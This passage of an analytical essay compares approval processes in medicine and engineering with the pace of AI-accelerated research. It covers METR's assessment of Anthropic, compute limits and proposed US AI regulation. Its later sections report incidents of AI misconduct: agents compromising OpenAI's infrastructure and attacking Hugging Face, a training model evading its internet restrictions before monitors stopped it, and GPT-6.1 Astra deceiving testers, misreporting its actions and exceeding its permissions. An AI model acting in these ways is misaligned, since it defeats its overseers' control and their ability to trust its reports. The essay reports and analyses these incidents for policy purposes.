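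The selection also affects the argument about regulators. Reporters could photograph the children harmed by thalidomide, but nobody can identify which stroke victims would have lived if a blood pressure drug had arrived five years earlier. A fairer study would include every treatment proposed in a given year, even the forgotten ones, and compare what happened to patients where doctors adopted each one early and where they waited.

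## How engineering approved and adopted new technology

Engineers can often test a new design by breaking it, which doctors cannot do with patients. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they snapped, at 154 percent of the highest load it expected in service. The rules required 150 percent. The extra 50 percent is a safety margin that allows for weak batches of metal, wear and mistakes in the calculations. Drug developers use margins too, for example by setting the first human dose well below the dose that harmed animals. But they can predict a body's response much less accurately than an engineer can predict a beam's.

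Once engineers understand what makes a kind of structure safe, they can publish a code, which is a set of rules on materials, dimensions and tests. An engineer who follows the code for a bridge doesn't need a trial to show that the bridge will stand, whereas a new drug needs its own trials. A licensed engineer often has to sign the design too, and can lose the licence for negligence. For an airliner, a government agency must certify, or approve, the design before the plane can carry passengers.

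### Boiler codes

Many engineering rules exist because something failed. James Watt opposed high-pressure steam engines because he expected them to explode. Other engineers built them after his patent expired in 1800, and explosions on American steamboats killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848, according to Nancy Leveson's article in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers added safety valves, and lead plugs designed to melt when a boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Nobody yet understood how pressure built up in a boiler, and operators could get more work out of an engine by overriding the valve. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia studied the explosions for six years and recommended legislation in 1836. Congress did not pass an effective steamboat law until 1852, and the 16-year delay seems to have protected only the owners of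 unsafe boilers.

France acted before it had any explosions. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, explains that it had only about 200 steam engines in the early 1820s, so the government could impose rules without making many owners replace equipment. From 1828 the walls of a boiler needed a minimum thickness:

t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimetres, d the boiler's diameter in centimetres and n its working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across that worked at 5 atmospheres needed walls 10.2 millimetres thick. The French safety factor was ten, twice what an association of British boiler users recommended.

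Britain had no such rules for factory boilers, yet in the 1860s boilers exploded at about the same rate in Britain and France, roughly 6 a year for every 10,000. Among British boilers that insurance companies inspected, the rate was about 2. Owners who bought insurance may have been more careful anyway, but the insurers' inspectors also came five times a year and looked inside the boiler once, while a French government engineer came once and looked only at the outside. A thick wall makes a new boiler stronger, but somebody still has to check it for corrosion. One insurer charged 17 shillings a year for inspecting a boiler and 3 for insuring it.

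The United States had no national rules for factory boilers, and few owners bought insurance. Fressoz gives these rates for 1882 to 1892:

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

Rules and inspections explain only part of the difference, because many American boilers were cheap machines in remote sawmills.

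In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. A manager at a boiler insurance company found no sign of carelessness and thought nobody could have discovered the defect, according to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced a national code in 1914. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* recounts that some manufacturers fought the code, including one engineer who called it propaganda for state control.

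The code also helped manufacturers. States had been writing their own rules, and Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an official who had seen a boiler with 22 different stamps on it. In 1919 a national board of inspectors set out to replace them with a single stamp. According to ASME, 49 states have now written parts of the code into law. The United States already had about 100,000 boilers in 1890, so the code did not start the spread of steam, but it let a manufacturer sell the same boiler in many states and gave engineers a safer basis for raising the pressure. A typical engine ran at 80 pounds per square inch in 1890, and the first boiler to reach 1,800 started work in the 1930s. Much of that increase came from better steel and welding.

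### Electric motors in steam factories

Factories could install electric motors without any agency's approval, but electrification still took more than 40 years. American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. The economic historian Paul David (1990) reports that motors provided less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses this history to support their forecast for AI.

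A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned iron shafts along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and every shaft turned all day even if only one machine was in use. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how owners at first replaced the engine with a motor and left everything else alone. At a Connecticut textile mill, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and repair one part of the factory without stopping the rest.

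Owners of working steam factories had a good reason to delay switching to electricity. Suppose a factory costs $40 a day to finance, and running it costs $80 a day with steam or $60 with electricity. Someone building a new factory would choose electricity, at a total of $100 a day instead of $120. Someone who already has a steam factory must pay the $40 for that building either way, so they compare $80 a day to keep running it with $100 a day for a new electric one. They keep using steam until the building wears out or electricity gets much cheaper.

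David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American manufacturing had raised its output relative to its labour and capital by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Wages and investment also rose in the 1920s, so electric motors don't explain the whole improvement. Regulation mattered too, though it applied to the power companies and not to the motors. These companies had largely escaped control by individual towns and built regional networks under state regulation, which made electricity much cheaper.

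A laboratory that uses AI to write more proposals for the same committees and instruments is like a mill that only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor. The startup Capable, which built its own animal facility and got its protocols approved in advance, is more like a factory designed around electric motors.

### Lifts without operators

In the usual account, passengers were afraid of automatic lifts. Henn (2015) reported for NPR that inventors had an automatic lift around 1900 but that the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with it. Gizmodo dates the turning point to 1945, when New York's lift operators went on strike and 1.5 million office workers could not get to their jobs.

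The Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945) describes thousands of idle workers on the fifth day of the New York strike. But the city still had 35,000 lift operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, by the union president's count in a news item reposted by Realtime1960s. That fall of about 9 percent a year looks more like owners gradually replacing old equipment than New Yorkers changing their minds during the strike.

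Early automatic lifts were also poorly suited to busy office buildings. The common push-button type finished one passenger's trip before accepting another call, which was tolerable in a small block of flats. Gray, in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, dates one of the first automatic systems for managing lift traffic to 1925. Otis, the lift manufacturer, did not install a system that could run a group of office lifts without attendants until 1950. According to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*, operators were kept because lifts still needed them for essential tasks and because passengers found them reassuring. Fear therefore explains some of the 50 years, but for much of that time the technology was not ready. Manufacturers eased some of the fear cheaply with a recorded voice, a telephone and a large red stop button.

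Lift operators had also provided security, which automatic lifts were not designed to do. In 1953 a union leader warned tenants that operators prevented robberies and assaults, according to a clipping in Pessimists Archive. He was protecting 4,000 members' jobs, but his warning had some basis. By 1963 some women in New York would not get into an empty lift, and some newer buildings had installed cameras. Anyone who removes a person from an approval step should find out what else that person was doing.

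### Alloy 617: what a new material has to pass

After the measurements that ended DeBardeleben's imaginary search for a material, an alloy for a nuclear reactor would still have to get into the ASME code, as Alloy 617 did in 2019. Idaho National Laboratory's *Commercial alloy qualified for new use, expanding nuclear operating temperature* (2020) reports that this took 12 years and cost the US Department of Energy $15 million, not counting earlier research. The code had allowed only five materials in high-temperature reactors. Alloy 617 was the first addition in 30 years, according to the Department of Energy's *New Alloy Material Approved for Use in High-Temperature Nuclear Plants* (2020).

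The slowest tests measure creep, the gradual stretching of hot metal under a steady load. Engineers may extrapolate to about three times the length of a test, so approval for 100,000 hours (11.4 years) of service needs about 33,000 hours (3.75 years) of data. As with long drug trials, adding samples would not shorten the test.

The votes took another three years. Under the plan in *Draft ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Cases and Technical Bases* (Wright, 2021), the rules on permitted stress had to pass a working group, four rounds of subgroups and committees, and finally the committee responsible for nuclear components. The members are volunteers who meet four times a year, so six rounds would take a year and a half even if every group agreed at its first meeting. Some of the extra time went into reviving a procedure that nobody had used for decades.

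That leaves 5.25 years for everything else, including shorter tests, analysis and drafting. The table treats the stages as sequential, although some probably overlapped.

| What changes | Creep test | Votes | Other work | Total years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.75 | 3 | 5.25 | 12 | 1 |
| Votes take one year | 3.75 | 1 | 5.25 | 10 | 1.2 |
| AI cuts the other work to six months | 3.75 | 3 | 0.5 | 7.25 | 1.7 |
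| Both | 3.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 2.3 |
| Only the creep test remains | 3.75 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.2 |

Long-duration testing therefore accounts for a little under a third of the time. The length of these tests depends partly on physics and partly on a rule. For ordinary pressure vessels, the code accepts 10,000 hours of data for 100,000 hours of service. If AI predictions could justify the same ratio for reactors, the test would take 14 months. Researchers could check such predictions on old alloys by giving a model the early results and hiding the later ones. But there is a good reason for the stricter limit for reactors. In some chromium steels used in power stations, the metal's structure changed after years of heat, and the authorities had to lower the permitted stresses because shorter tests had overestimated the steel's strength. The limit matters more for longer service, since approving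 a component for 60 years at a factor of three would require 20 years of tests.

An entirely new alloy would probably take longer to approve than Alloy 617, which was already used in jet engines and fossil-fuel power stations. American, German and Japanese researchers had studied Alloy 617 for reactors in the 1980s, and its supporters submitted and then withdrew a draft rule in the early 1990s. The committees also rarely consider a material until a company says it needs one, so a list of a thousand promising compositions would not start the process.

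The committees approved Alloy 617 before researchers fully understood it. They approved separate rules for use below 425°C and for use up to about 950°C, where creep matters much more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed both sets of rules in January 2023, more than three years after the final vote. Even after the alloy had entered the code, Idaho National Laboratory's *Results of Initial Alloy 617 High Temperature Crack Growth Testing* noted that researchers knew little about slow crack growth in it.

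### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. American law lets the agency delegate many checks to the manufacturer's own employees, who are supposed to act for the agency. The FAA has done this for decades because it has too few engineers to check everything itself. On the MAX, it passed more of the work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, letting it move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Important FAA reviewers did not hear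 of the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that FAA specialists would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had known its full details. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. In September 2020 a committee of the House of Representatives blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts after Boeing objected, so returning every check to the FAA would not have been enough. Indonesian investigators also listed a badly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's response as causes.

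None of these inquiries recommended ending delegation. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation judged the system sound in January 2020 and doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. The evidence is therefore strongest against using reviewers who depend on the designer for both their jobs and their information.

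The FAA also had a chance to act after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

### Driverless cars

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal regulator can order a recall afterwards. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for the cars, a second agency licenses paid rides, and cities have little formal say.

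Waymo, the largest American operator, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The distance is still short for judging deaths, because American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles and average drivers would have been involved in only about three.

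On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops reported on November 30 that the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

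The freeway incidents are consistent with the crash figures, because an average over millions of ordinary miles is a poor guide to rare situations, and cars that share software can all make the same mistake. California's response was sensible because it covered only the roads where the problem had appeared. Banning city rides too would have sent many passengers back to human drivers, who injure people more often by Waymo's figures.

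### Designs that come from AI

An AI-generated design should be approved quickly if it uses listed materials in a familiar way. Software can check a pressure vessel against the code's limits, and an engineer can sign it within days. If the AI invents the alloy as well, the alloy must first go through the approval process that Alloy 617 completed in 2019. The delay therefore depends mostly on how new the design is, and AI is most useful when it finds something new.

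Even familiar designs could become less safe. The French formula required a boiler wall of 10.2 millimetres, and a builder who could buy only 12-millimetre plate would have made the wall 18 percent thicker than necessary. A program set to save metal would specify 10.2 millimetres every time. Codes reflect experience with structures that often exceeded the minimum, so code writers may need to raise some margins once designs regularly meet only the minimum.

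The historical comparison is weakest for the work of approval itself, because AI, unlike a steam engine, can do some of that work. It can prepare test data for a committee, or redo a safety assessment each time a designer changes something. An independent reviewer with such a tool might have noticed that MCAS had become four times as powerful, if Boeing had been required to hand over the current design. But manufacturers will also be able to use these tools to write more persuasive applications.

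Learning from accidents also works less well for some AI-generated designs than it did for boilers. Each boiler explosion was limited to one boat or factory, and engineers could study the wreckage before the next. A flaw in software that millions of machines share, or in an organism that can spread, might do most of its damage before anyone writes a rule. Rules are also easier to impose early, as France found. When Britain's Parliament considered a boiler standard in 1817, the country already had thousands of boilers, and applying the standard to all of them was impractical.

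## Research that needs few outside approvals

A company with a new idea for training an AI model can try it without asking anyone outside the company. In the United States, no federal law requires it to get approval before releasing the result either. The view that institutions determine how fast research moves is weakest for work like this, which is common. In the US National Science Foundation's surveys, software and other information companies account for roughly a quarter of business research spending, and drug makers for about a sixth. Pure mathematics also needs few outside approvals, as does much laboratory chemistry until someone wants to sell the product.

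AI development matters most here because better AI could speed up the other fields. Narayanan and Kapoor call this stage invention and expected it to move quickly, so fast progress in AI does not by itself contradict them. AI that speeds up its own development and then also shortens the slow steps in other fields would count against their view.

### Three measures of AI-led research

OpenAI measures its coding agents' total running time in eight-hour workdays. In mid-August 2026, its research staff used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, equivalent to roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the people's.

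OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, since running time does not show this. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Use varied among researchers, with the median researcher using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices and the top tenth more than $7,000.

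Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude also collaborated with staff on about 90 percent of their work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate a similar model, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate also measures Claude's share of the work rather than its share of the progress. If that 26 percent had taken no time and everything else had gone at its old speed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times.

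The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

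Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Work like the two open-ended papers that Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected hardly counts in the index. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a speed-up for one person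 does not mean an equal speed-up for the company.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Staff told METR that most of the help came from AI assisting people rather than from fully autonomous work, so the 26 percent that Claude led is probably not the main reason for the faster pace.

Before the assessment was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that publishing it would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable worry, but drug companies show their trade secrets to a regulator that can refuse approval, a power METR did not have. METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August and found that the public version "overall understates"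 the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models.

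### Whether computing power caps the speed-up

To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it, which can occupy many chips for days or weeks. If AI gives them ten times as many ideas but no more chips, most of the ideas have to wait. OpenAI expects computing power to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired many more chips, so it is unclear how much AI agents contributed.

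People who doubt that there is a firm cap reply that better researchers can do more with the same chips. A better researcher tests ideas on small models first, catches bugs before an expensive run, and drops experiments that would not change anyone's mind. Researchers can also make training more efficient, and halving the computing a run needs is as useful as doubling the number of chips.

Estimates differ on how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of roughly 40 times, about ten times what it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times, and suggests that a model by the AI Futures Project implies about 8.

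The table extends each estimate to researchers who work 100 times faster. The third column applies Amdahl's law, which treats the waiting time for chips as fixed. The last column assumes that progress rises with a fixed power of researchers' speed, so more thinking can always make up for some lack of compute.

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up of researchers that doubles progress | Progress at 100 times, fixed waiting time | Progress at 100 times, thought replaces some computing |
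|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Anthropic | 40 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The choice of estimate matters a great deal if thought can replace computing, but hardly matters if waiting time is fixed, because progress then never much exceeds two and a half times its old rate.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which is evidence that better methods can raise the pace. But Anthropic's computing power kept growing, so nobody has observed what happens when that growth stops. A doubling of the pace is also consistent with every row of the table, in either column. A fourfold increase, with computing power growing no faster than before, would be hard to reconcile with fixed waiting times in any row.

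METR saw no sign that computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of faster growth is limited evidence for that, and METR can only estimate the size of the increase as between 1.3 and 3 times.

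Adding computing power also requires some outside approvals. A new data centre needs planning permission from the local council and a connection from the electricity grid operator, both of which work more slowly than a software team. If progress comes to depend mostly on more chips, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will apply to AI companies better than it does now.

### Choosing the direction and stopping the work

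People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a very small fraction of what the agents write. The amount of text is an imperfect measure of planning, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence. Anthropic has tested judgement more directly by stopping real research sessions at difficult points and comparing Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project, but the trend suggests that waiting for people to choose a direction will slow the work less each year, unless companies decide to leave that choice to people.

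Safety reviews can stop work. After OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 7 it restricted its Astra models further because early evidence suggested that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for Astra work fell by 59.2 percent, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the loss, which implies that total computing power use fell by only about 2 percent. The restriction moved research to other models, which is appropriate if Astra was the danger. A government that wanted to slow AI development as a whole would have to restrict the total computing power used.

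The time people take to respond also matters. On September 20 a model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. People may have spent some of that time working out what had happened, but an agent can do a lot in those hours.

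### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on September 28, a day before its annual developer conference. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

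The faults came with an improvement, as the model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. An agent that keeps trying is also more likely to try something it shouldn't, and a benchmark of completed tasks could reward both habits. People therefore had to decide how much disobedience was too much, and OpenAI's staff held the model back against the company's short-term commercial interest. Anthropic released a competing model the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available in November. If the tests were right, keeping an unreliable agent away from people's email and files was well worth a delay of a month or two.

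This is good evidence that a company's own review can stop a release, but weaker evidence that such reviews are enough. OpenAI chose the tests and the standard, which it could have lowered without breaking a law. The public also hears more easily about the models a company holds back than about the doubts it overrules. And the review came before release, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

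### Proposals for outside approval in the United States

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, 2026, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

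Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most like drug approval, because a company would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government step in but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the pace METR estimates, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in three years.

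A court could act sooner. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and has asked for an order barring the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

The case for outside approval is that the company deciding whether a model is safe also profits from selling it, while other people bear some of the harm. Hugging Face, for example, did not agree to take part in OpenAI's security test. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of reviewers depending on the manufacturer for their jobs and information. In September Amodei called for government regulation, although rules that bind everyone would also protect Anthropic from rivals that do not slow down.

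President Trump responded by calling fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejecting new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted companies to rely on independent evaluators. The Astra decision gives Altman's position some support, but a voluntary system depends on the least careful company, and Altman can answer only for OpenAI.

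Two other objections are stronger than Trump's. Frances Kelsey could ask for proof that thalidomide was safe for a fetus, but no equivalent test shows that an AI agent will behave well in untested situations. Without one, a regulator might delay every model and still approve a dangerous one. Several generations of models would also be released during a review as long as the FDA's ten months, and the review would delay models that help people find security flaws or design drugs.

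For harm that starts inside the laboratory, requiring approval before a dangerous experiment is better than requiring it before release. Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the agents involved. Evaluators inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could have examined the test beforehand.

### When trials move abroad

Strict rules in one country may move research to another. Medicine has the longest record of this. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that more than 1,250 new drugs entered development in China in 2024, compared with about 1,440 in the United States. The Chinese figure was 160 in 2015. Europe's share of the world's commercial trials fell from 22 percent in 2013 to 12 percent in 2023, according to the drug industry's European federation, EFPIA.

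Approval times only partly explain why companies run early trials in China and Australia. Since 2018, a company in China has been able to start a trial if the regulator does not object within 60 working days, much longer than the FDA's 30 calendar days. China has since introduced a 30-working-day review for some innovative drugs, which is still about six weeks. But doctors at Chinese hospitals can start some early studies with the hospital's own approval, and large hospitals recruit patients quickly. Australia usually lets early trials start on notification, but it also refunds up to 43.5 percent of small companies' research spending, so companies may go there as much for the money as for the speed.

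Other countries have changed their rules in response. Competition from China was one reason for the American government's Operation TrialBlazer. Britain, worried about a fall in commercial trials, made regulations in 2025 that let sponsors start some lower-risk trials by notifying the regulator. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed shorter deadlines for approving trials. These changes mostly cut waiting and paperwork, and companies still need much the same evidence to sell a drug.

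China's history suggests that a country can make its reviews faster and stricter at the same time. In 2015 its regulator had a backlog of about 22,000 applications. It hired several hundred reviewers and cleared most of the backlog within about three years. In the same period it told companies to check the trial data behind 1,622 applications, and companies withdrew most of them, including many that had not merited reviewers' time.

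In March 2022 the FDA also refused to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug whose main trial took place only in China. Its advisers had voted 14 to 1 the month before that the drug needed further testing, because the trial had no American patients and compared the drug with an older treatment. A company that moves a trial abroad must therefore still meet the FDA's standard to sell the drug in the United States, and the move may leave volunteers with weaker protection.

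A regulator can keep a badly tested drug out of its country's pharmacies, but it cannot keep out an attack by an AI agent trained in another country. Loose rules in one country can therefore harm people in countries with strict ones. This strengthens the case for an international agreement and weakens the case for one country acting alone, although a single country can still protect people from what its own companies do.

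### Shorter approvals or longer queues

Faster AI development would not shorten a creep test or a year of follow-up. It could shorten the preparation and checking around them, and has already done so in mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge and Claude's proof the day after its release, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). At OpenAI, several support teams that held sessions to help researchers with failing experiments found that fewer people came because agents now solved the problems, and one team stopped holding them.

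In both cases, the people responsible could adopt the new tool as soon as it worked. A drug regulator or a standards committee first has to find out how often the tool is wrong, and may then have to change its rules. Applicants can immediately start using AI to produce more applications.

Suppose an office receives 100 files a month and can handle 100. AI doubles the number it receives, and two years later the office adopts an AI tool that lets it handle 300 a month. By then 2,400 files are waiting. The office can now clear 100 more files a month than it receives, so it needs another two years to remove the backlog. After four years the office is faster and has spare capacity, but for most of that time applicants would have seen only a longer queue.

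If submissions keep growing, the backlog may never clear. ICLR's submissions tripled in a year, so a tool that tripled its reviewers' output would only have kept up. Faster AI development is therefore likely to lengthen queues at first. It will shorten them later only where reviewing a submission is mostly reasoning and the institution adopts good tools faster than applicants find new ways to use theirs. An agency can shorten the period of longer queues by testing its tools now on old submissions whose outcomes it already knows.
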